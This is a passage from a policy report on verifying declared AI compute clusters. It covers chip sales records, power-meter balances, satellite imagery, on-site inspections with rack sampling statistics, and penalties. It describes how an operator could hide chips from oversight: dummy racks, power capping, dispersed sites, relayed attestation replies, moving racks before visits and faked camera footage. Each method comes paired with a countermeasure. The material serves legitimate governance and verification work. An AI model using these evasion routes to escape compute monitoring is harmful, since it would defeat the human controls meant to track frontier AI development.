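| Insurance policies | Value, owner and location of the equipment | Equipment that nobody insured |

Sales records give the most exact check on the number of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have officials collect several years of these records from chip makers, distributors and server builders, and compare the purchases with the declared clusters. Domestic authorities would see all the records, and foreign inspectors would see samples.

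Suppose makers shipped 54,000 chips to the example campus, but the operator declared only 50,400 and reported no removals. The difference is 3,600 chips, or 50 racks. The sales records can't show whether those racks are running in an undeclared room, sitting in a warehouse or on their way abroad, so officials would ask the operator to account for the missing serial numbers.

Customs entries allow the same kind of check on imported chips. The campus received 1,440 new chips during the year, enough for 20 racks. If customs entries showed 30 racks imported for the same address, someone should explain the other ten.

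Air permits are useful because backup diesel generators normally need them, and many local governments put the applications online. Epoch AI notes that companies often install enough generators to power the whole site, but that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup. The example campus has 60 generators of 2.5 MW each, or 150 MW in total. This matches its contract with the utility, but someone who mistook it for the site's peak power draw would estimate 63,000 chips.

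Company accounts give only a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which comes to $2.6 billion for the campus. The leasing firm that owns 15% of the chips should therefore have spent about $390 million. Accounts showing $600 million of equipment leased to this site would imply about 11,600 chips instead of the declared 7,560. But prices vary a lot, and a company with equipment at ten sites usually publishes one total.

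An insurer would normally want to know what equipment it was covering and where. The 3,600 missing chips would be worth $186 million, at about $52,000 per chip including its share of the server and network. Their owner could leave them off the policy to keep them out of the insurer's files, but would then bear the full loss if a fire destroyed them.

Baker and colleagues would also use documents from companies that supply other specialized data center equipment. A maker of large chillers, for example, knows where it delivered them.

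Most of these records rely on information from the operator or a tenant. The developer fills in its own permit application, and the policyholder lists its own equipment. These records could all contain the same false number, so their agreement is weak evidence that a declaration is accurate. The manufacturer's shipping records and the utility's meter readings are better evidence because neither comes from the party filing the declaration.

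### The power balance

The meter is most useful when officials know how far an honest site could differ from the expected figure. For the example campus, that figure is a peak of 120 MW. Suppose that the PUE could be off by 5% and the power per chip by 10%. If the two errors are independent, they will sometimes partly cancel out, so the combined error is less than 15%:

√(5² + 10²) = 11.2%.

That is a margin of about 13 MW in either direction, so some 5,600 undeclared chips could run on the campus without pushing the meter reading outside the expected range. Those chips could do 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and at 40% of that speed they would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven months. The 3,600 chips missing from the sales comparison would also fit within the margin.

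A metered peak of 138 MW would be outside the expected range, and the operator would need to explain it. If the whole 18 MW excess came from extra chips, it would take about 7,560 of them. Hot weather alone could not explain the peak, because all the connected equipment the operator declared, including spare cooling units, adds up to 135 MW. A contractor working on the third building might be using the power, or the operator might have added equipment and not yet reported it.

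Officials should ask the operator about such a reading rather than treat it as proof of a false declaration. If the 5% and 10% are typical errors (standard deviations) rather than outer limits, about one honest site in 11 would produce a reading of at least 138 MW by chance. A low reading is even weaker evidence, since tenants may have left some chips idle.

Operators can narrow the margin by installing more meters (sub-metering). A meter on each hall's IT supply excludes cooling, so the PUE no longer matters. On its own, this only reduces the number of chips that could go unnoticed from 5,600 to about 5,000, because the 10% error in power per chip remains.

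Comparing the halls with one another helps much more. All 20 halls had the same chip model when the operator first declared them, so an error in the power per chip would affect each hall in the same way. If 19 halls drew 5 MW at full load and one drew 5.5 MW, that hall might contain 250 extra chips. An operator could avoid standing out by adding the same number of chips to every hall. To catch that, the registrar could compare sites that use the same model and work out how much power each chip really draws. If that reduced the error to 2%, only about 1,000 chips could go unnoticed on the whole campus.

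Sub-meters can also show where unexplained power goes. Suppose the utility's meter reads 138 MW, the hall meters add up to 100 MW, and cooling and losses take 20 MW. The remaining 18 MW isn't reaching any declared hall, so there may be an undeclared room. The operator owns the hall meters and could tamper with them, but their total still has to fit the utility's reading.

Even with better meters, the balance could miss undeclared chips, because administrators can set many chips to use less power in exchange for some speed. If the operator lowered each chip's draw by 10%, it could run 56,000 chips on the power it declared for 50,400. Sales records would be a better way to find the extra 5,600.

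### Estimating capacity from above

Satellite images let officials check a site without relying on anyone's paperwork. Epoch AI uses them to estimate the size of AI data centers, and a registrar could do the same.

The analyst first confirms that the building is a data center. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

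Next, the analyst identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans, which takes images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and size of the fans are a good guide to how much heat a unit can remove. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

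total power = IT power × PUE at the peak.

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Suppose the example campus has 110 chillers that can each remove 1 MW of heat, and the overhead is 1.1. Dividing 110 MW by 1.1 gives an estimated IT power of 100 MW, which is correct. If there were also 11 spare chillers, the estimate would rise to 110 MW, because an image doesn't show which units are spares.

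For total power, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information. The campus's operator is in the second group, so the estimate would be 140 MW instead of 120 MW. Officials should therefore compare the IT power first.

The last step is to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI often has to guess the chip model from what the company was buying about three months before the site opened. For some chips, it multiplies the power of the chip alone by 1.74 to cover the rest of the IT equipment. For the campus, this would give 1.2 kW × 1.74, or 2.09 kW per chip, and a total of about 47,900 chips, which is 5% too few.

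Real estimates can be much further off. Product specifications suggest that a unit's cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI's results were almost exactly right in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, and ranged from 77% to 118% of other reference figures. One of the two cases may be a Google site in Omaha, where the model gave 210.5 MW and a permit implied about 212 MW. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the reference data, so it might do worse on new sites. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. For the example campus, that range would correspond to between 36,000 and about 71,000 chips.

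Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a large error in a power estimate. Epoch AI first mistook the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

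Several independent estimates are better than one. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates, based on reported power, cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Substations can provide another estimate of a site's power supply. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility said that one new substation would supply 150 MW. A second looked about the same size in satellite images, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it would also supply 150 MW. The utility's plans matched this estimate. The inference would have been much weaker if the utility had not published the first substation's capacity.

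Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study computing power, argued in late 2024 that it is hard to tell from images how many chips a site has, what type they are, and how much power it uses. The error ranges support their argument. An image of the example campus could reveal a missing building, but not a missing rack.

### When images and company claims disagree

Images are better for checking construction dates. The Federation of American Scientists compared images with announcements by Khazna, a data center company building a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Like the example campus, the site was to have 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna said on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations. In late August, what looked like the steel frame was still not quite complete.

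Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", so this doesn't prove it lied. But the company had also said the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. The building had no roof at a time when a registrar relying on the first announcement would have expected it to hold 100 MW of computing.

Images can also show that a site doesn't match its permit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company started removing the extra turbines. It got approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and an October satellite image showed 12. Turbine counts would help registry officials estimate on-site generation, which the utility's meter doesn't record.

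A registrar could afford to check hundreds of sites with satellite images. Free images with 10-meter pixels show when a developer clears land. Sharper recent images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so officials could buy them only for sites where something had changed or the figures didn't match. Photographs taken during construction may also show where the rows of racks will go, which nobody can see after the roof is on.

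### What thermal images add

An ordinary image shows how much cooling equipment a site has, and a thermal image can show whether it is giving off heat. If the operator declared Building B empty but its chillers were hot, the declaration would be wrong. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started operating.

Satellites may soon become more useful for checking declarations. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be enough to show heat from data halls, chillers and substations, but the method is a proposal for future research and has not been tested.

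Estimating megawatts from temperature would be harder, because wind, sunshine and fan speed all affect how hot the equipment looks. Using the temperature of the surrounding land is even more doubtful. One study of NASA satellite data found that land temperatures rose by about 2°C on average when data centers opened, but the blogger Masley disputes that the effect is real.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

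All the checks so far start with an address. To find an undeclared site, officials would need a lead, which in a country with an open economy would often be paperwork. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how developers plan projects through holding companies, such as Wildcat LLC for Meta, which conceal the owner's name but not the building.

Analysts often find such sites without much effort. After Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched satellite images of the county for newly cleared land and compared the buildings there with those at an Amazon site in Indiana. It also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for a Meta site. A registrar could start with better leads, including chip sales with no matching declaration, large new utility customers and air permits for dozens of generators.

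How well this works depends on the site's size. The table follows the analysis in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and adds the number of chips at the example campus.

| H100-equivalents | Campus's chips | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant; hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building |
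| 1,000 | 400 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 40 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-meter container |

According to one analysis, sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but detection becomes much harder below that size. The evidence for this is thin because it relies heavily on one program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Even a program that found every data center would be of little use if it also flagged thousands of warehouses. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers from images alone without knowing where to look.

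The 10,000 figure will also become less reassuring as chips improve. A 10 MW site could hold about 6,000 H100s. The same site could hold enough of the campus's chips to equal 10,500 H100s, or enough of the future model described earlier to equal nearly 14,000.

Utility records have a similar limit, because they are more useful for finding large data centers than small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for officials to look at each one. Millions of ordinary businesses use about 0.1 MW, so a container of chips drawing that much would not stand out.

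A data center that generates its own power would stay out of the utility's records, but its turbines have exhaust stacks and need fuel, which also leave traces. A grid connection would be hard to hide as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that large power lines are visible even in public satellite images, and that satellites could see the construction needed to bury them. It suggests inspecting aluminum smelters, which use similar amounts of power, in case someone has turned one into a data center.

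*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater is technically feasible, but that the repairs needed during a large training run would be extremely difficult. Mines would be easier to work in, and ordinary industrial buildings easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention. Such buildings may be easier to detect than an underwater site once they are running, but much harder to notice during construction.

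**Dispersal.** An operator could also split the campus into 24 sites of 2,100 chips, each drawing 5 MW. Every site would be below the size that satellites reliably find, and slow links between them might be enough for some kinds of training. The drawback is that 24 sites need more landlords, deliveries and technicians. If each site had a 5% chance of discovery in a year, independent of the others, the chance that officials would find at least one would be

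1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%.

The 5% figure is invented, and finding one site would not necessarily lead to the others. But it could if the site's chip serial numbers or employees identified the company behind the rest.

Published work gives no reliable figure for the chance of finding a hidden site. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on November 6, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

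Koopmanschap and Barten use chip sales to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They say nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

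*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes more confident claims about what a determined government could do at home. Its targets are to monitor all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. The plan gives satellite images no role at 100 H100-equivalents and rates them as only somewhat useful at 1,000, where it rates sales records as very useful. A registry covering sites that small would therefore need chip makers' records before satellite images.

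## Inspecting the site

Inspectors can answer some questions only by visiting the site. If makers' records show that 3,600 more chips went to the example campus than its operator declared, someone has to walk through the buildings to see whether the buildings contain 50 extra racks. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start physical inspections immediately, whereas most of the technical methods in their review still need years of research.

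### The order of a visit

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspections could work under US export controls. The company would first send its serial-number list, a rack map, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will guide the inspectors. Having to assemble all this for each visit would give an operator days of warning. A registry that already held the hall plan and a nightly hash of the equipment list could give a few hours' notice instead. The operator would hand over the full list when the inspectors arrived, and they would check it against the hash.

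Inspectors would also check identities. Avellar and Grunewald report that one defendant in the dummy-server case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Next, the inspectors compare the floor plan with the building. They measure the rooms along each corridor and add up the lengths. If the total is eight meters shorter than the outside wall, the plan may omit a room. They also follow the main power cables and cooling pipes, since a hidden hall would need both.

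The inspectors wait until then to choose racks at random, so that nobody can prepare the chosen ones in advance. At each rack they read the serial numbers, compare them with the list, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and check that the equipment works.

To check the network, inspectors pick some of the 4,480 cables between Buildings A and B, follow each one from switch to switch, and look for cables that aren't on the diagram. They photograph the utility's meter and the hall meters while the racks are running, which gives the registrar fresh figures for the power balance. Then they choose ten dates from the past year and ask for the door records, switch settings and repair tickets from those days. If the operator reported that 72 chips left for repair on one of those dates, there should be a repair ticket and a shipping document.

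The inspectors finish by writing a report on the chips they checked, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and what should happen next. Avellar and Grunewald propose attaching photographs stamped with the time and place. The operator should see the findings before the inspectors leave, because it is much easier to settle a dispute about a rack while everyone can still look at it.

### How many racks to check

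Suppose a site has N racks, of which d are false, meaning that the declared chips aren't there. If inspectors check n racks at random, the chance that they miss every false one is

C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten racks, two of them false, and three inspected, that is 56 ÷ 120, or 47%.

Suppose 14 of the 700 racks on the example campus are false and inspectors check 134, leaving 566 unchecked. The chance that the first false rack is among the unchecked ones is 566 ÷ 700, or 81%. If it is, the chance for the second is 565 ÷ 699, and so on. Multiplying all 14 fractions gives a 4.9% chance that the inspectors miss every false rack, so they have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

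| False racks | Chips missing | Racks to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 665 |
| 5 | 360 | 315 |
| 14 | 1,008 | 134 |
| 35 (one hall) | 2,520 | 57 |
| 56 | 4,032 | 36 |

Nuclear inspectors use a shortcut. The IAEA calculates

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where β is the acceptable chance of missing everything and D is the smallest number of false items that would matter. For the campus this gives 135 racks. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact answer is never more than three below the shortcut in the cases that matter for nuclear inspections.

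The IAEA sets D by working out how many containers someone would have to empty to get a worrying amount of nuclear material. A registry could set D the same way. If it needed to detect only losses large enough to build a cluster of 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 4,000 of the campus's chips, checking 36 racks would be enough. An export-control officer would want to detect much smaller losses and would have to check far more racks.

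The size of the site makes little difference to how many racks inspectors need to check. If 2% of the racks were false at a site with 7,000 racks, they would need to check 147, compared with 134 on the example campus. At ten minutes a rack, three teams could check 134 racks in about seven and a half hours. By comparison, an inventory at a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, according to an IAEA description cited by Baker.

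The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every dummy rack they see. If each dummy had an independent one-in-five chance of fooling them, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 90%. But dummies are likely to be copies of each other, so a design that fools the inspectors once may fool them every time. In that case, checking more racks would hardly help, and a better test of each rack would help more.

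A rack may also be missing only some of its declared chips. If a tenant removed 18 of a rack's 72 chips, an inspector who read one serial number there would have a 75% chance of missing the removal. Inspectors should therefore read all 72 serial numbers in a rack, or choose individual chips at random from the full list of 50,400. If 1,008 chips were missing, checking about 150 chosen this way would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, regardless of which racks the tenant took them from.

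### Racks that are not on the list

Sampling from the operator's list can show that declared chips are missing, but it can't find undeclared ones. If the operator had 50 undeclared racks behind a locked door, inspectors could check all 700 declared racks without finding anything wrong. Even for the declared racks, a sample with no discrepancies only limits how many entries on the list are likely to be false. NAPPO, North America's plant protection organization, similarly warns inspectors of plant shipments that "sampling can never prove that a pest is truly absent."

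To find hidden chips, inspectors have to search places where the operator says there are none. Baker suggests counting everything in the server rooms, checking the identity of some of the chips there, and looking through storerooms and offices. The floor plan can help inspectors look for secret rooms. Fifty racks would need about 7 MW of IT power and more space than one of the campus's halls provides, so inspectors could concentrate on rooms with heavy cables and cooling. They could skip small closets, but a large plant room might hold a few racks.

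A search covers only the address on the warrant, so a domestic registry would need a separate power to inspect other places where officials suspect undeclared chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes such visits, called challenge inspections. A domestic version would probably require a judge's approval, because the owner of a suspected warehouse has not filed anything and may have nothing to do with AI.

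### Labels, keys, seals and cameras

The dummy-server case shows why a label is poor evidence. Inspectors can read serial numbers faster through the server's management software, but the operator controls that software and could make it display any list.

A cryptographic identity is much harder to copy than a serial number. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the maker's records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with this method, called attestation.

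A signed reply proves only that something with the right key answered. Scher and Thiergart consider key theft the main security problem in checking a chip's location remotely. A dummy could also forward the inspector's number over the internet to the real chip in another country and send back its answer. On-site inspectors could make relaying harder by disconnecting the rack from outside networks before the test.

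Between visits, trusted servers at known locations could time a chip's replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald report a rough prototype on H100 chips and say Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. They estimate that the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method can't locate chips that are switched off in a warehouse, and someone who took over a trusted server could falsify its measurements.

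Seals work best on things nobody needs to open. On the campus, inspectors could seal the crates holding the 288 spare chips or the door of an empty hall, but technicians would soon break a seal on a working rack. Baker notes that the IAEA checked about 25,000 seals for tampering in 2019 and 2020.

Cameras can record a door for months, but an operator might replace the footage with an old recording or an AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera in view of another and having it sign its footage with a cryptographic key. In a live video tour, the auditor could ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video check as less effective than a visit.

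| Evidence | How someone could defeat it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Move or copy it | In use |
| Serial number from software | Alter the software | In use |
| Signed reply from the chip | Steal the key or relay the reply | Built into advanced chips; proposed for inspections |
| Timed replies | Take over a trusted server or use faster links | Prototype tested; Nvidia product in development |
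| Seal | Forge or replace it | In use at nuclear sites |
| Camera | Feed it false pictures | Ordinary models on sale; IAEA-grade models not |
| Meter inside the chip that counts operations | Tamper with the chip | Research |

The meters in the last row are the furthest from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough chips would have them. Another research proposal, from Baker and colleagues, is to record random samples of the data passing between racks, which could reveal work that the tenant had not declared.

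### Chips moved before the visit

A genuine chip can still be somewhere other than its declared site for most of the year. An operator could run 50 of the campus's declared racks at a secret site an hour away and bring them back whenever an inspector is due. The inspector would find every serial number and signed reply correct.

Short notice is the simplest way to prevent an operator from returning racks before inspectors arrive. If a crew needs four hours to disconnect, transport and reinstall a rack, ten crews could return all 50 in 20 hours. A day's notice would give them enough time, but three hours wouldn't. If the rack logs and the hall meter show that 50 racks have been running for only an hour, inspectors should also be free to ask why.

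An operator with several sites could relabel racks and move them between sites to pass more than one inspection. Signed replies from the chips would expose the false identities. If the chips can't sign replies, inspectors could count the hardware at all the operator's sites on the same day. An operator with five sites would require five teams at once, so a registry might do this rarely and without a fixed schedule.

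While inspectors check hall 1, staff could also move chips from hall 2 into a room that the inspectors have already searched. Baker would have inspectors watch the exits and check anything that leaves a room they have not yet inspected.

A dishonest operator might explain a missing rack by claiming it was shipped out the day before the inspection. Baker suggests requiring data centers to keep chips for a minimum time after they arrive, as some nuclear plants do with their material. The 14 days' notice for large removals would also make it harder to lie about a recent shipment.

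Inspectors can also have chips sent to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking an owner abroad to send particular chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They think this would cause little disruption, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that technicians already replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the campus would replace about 227 chips a year anyway. If 2% of its chips were missing, a request for 20 would have a one-in-three chance of including at least one missing chip. Where four chips share a tray, though, the operator might have to remove 80 to send 20.

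### Who inspects, and what they may see

US officials already carry out similar checks on exports. The Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG 2026) describes two groups of staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). One uses shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to select risky shipments, and the other visits the buyers to see whether they still have the goods and are using them as intended. Agency staff have legal authority and no customer to please, but there are few of them. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that amount would still leave it short of resources.

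One proposal is to let accredited private auditors do some of the inspection work. No such accreditation system exists yet, and auditors may go easy on the companies that hire them. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment in the dummy-server case alleges that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped control access during audits and helped produce false leases for data center space. A registry could reduce this risk by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fee and having agency staff repeat a few of their visits.

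A grid regulator's staff would be well qualified to read meters and inspect generators, but they would need training to tell a working accelerator from a dummy, so it would make more sense for them to join the visit than to lead it.

Inspectors will see things that a competitor would like to know. Baker points out that countries accepted inspectors close to sensitive material under nuclear agreements, and thinks AI companies' concerns would be similarly manageable if researchers developed secure ways to inspect chips. Some precautions need no research. Inspectors could carry only the registry's devices, and a tenant's employee could accompany them in the tenant's halls. A signed reply identifies a chip without revealing what it is computing, so inspectors would not need to see the tenant's code or model. Routine visits should not include recording network traffic, because even a small sample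 could contain customers' data.

Photographs are harder to compromise on. The operator should be able to object to, but not delete, a picture that shows another tenant's equipment. Both sides could keep a sealed copy until someone independent ruled on the objection. Inspectors would also need a legal duty of confidentiality and a waiting period before they could work for a competitor.

### After a mismatch

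Many mismatches will have ordinary explanations. If one chip in 1,000 is out of order at any time, inspectors testing all 9,648 chips in 134 racks should expect about ten not to respond. A technician may have replaced a tray that morning, or someone may have swapped two digits when typing a serial number.

The inspectors would first send the operator a written query and seal the rack so that nobody could change it. The operator might have five working days to explain, with documents from the time of the event. A repair ticket would be enough to account for the replaced tray, and there would be no violation if the next quarterly filing wasn't due yet.

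If the explanation doesn't hold up, the next step is a recount. One false rack among 134 suggests about five on the whole campus, but there could be 20. Ten teams could check the other 566 racks in about nine and a half hours. The operator should pay for the recount if it finds more false racks. Otherwise, the registry should pay.

Before imposing a penalty, the registrar has to decide whether the operator made a mistake or lied. Honest mistakes tend to go in both directions, with a few chips too many declared in one hall and a few too few in another, while false entries usually favor the operator. Intent is much clearer if someone has moved labels, built a dummy or altered a log. The leniency for operators that correct their own mistakes should not extend to one that does so just after learning that inspectors are coming.

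Officials need deadlines too, because even a well-run inspection achieves little if nobody follows up on its findings. In a separate audit of checks meant to stop exports to Russia and Belarus, Commerce OIG (2026) found weaknesses in how BIS selected shipments, documented the results and completed enforcement actions.

Export law gives an idea of the possible penalties. Compute Law Blog puts the maximum civil penalty at $374,474 per violation and says recent enforcement actions have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. The U.S. Department of Justice says the most serious charge in the dummy-server case, conspiring to violate export controls, carries up to 20 years in prison.

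The effect of a per-violation fine depends on what counts as one violation. At about $52,000 per chip, 14 missing racks would be worth about $52 million. A single fine of $374,474 would be less than 1% of that. One fine per rack would total $5.2 million, and one per chip $377 million. A registry's law could treat an honest miscount as one violation, however many chips it involved, and a lie as one violation per chip.
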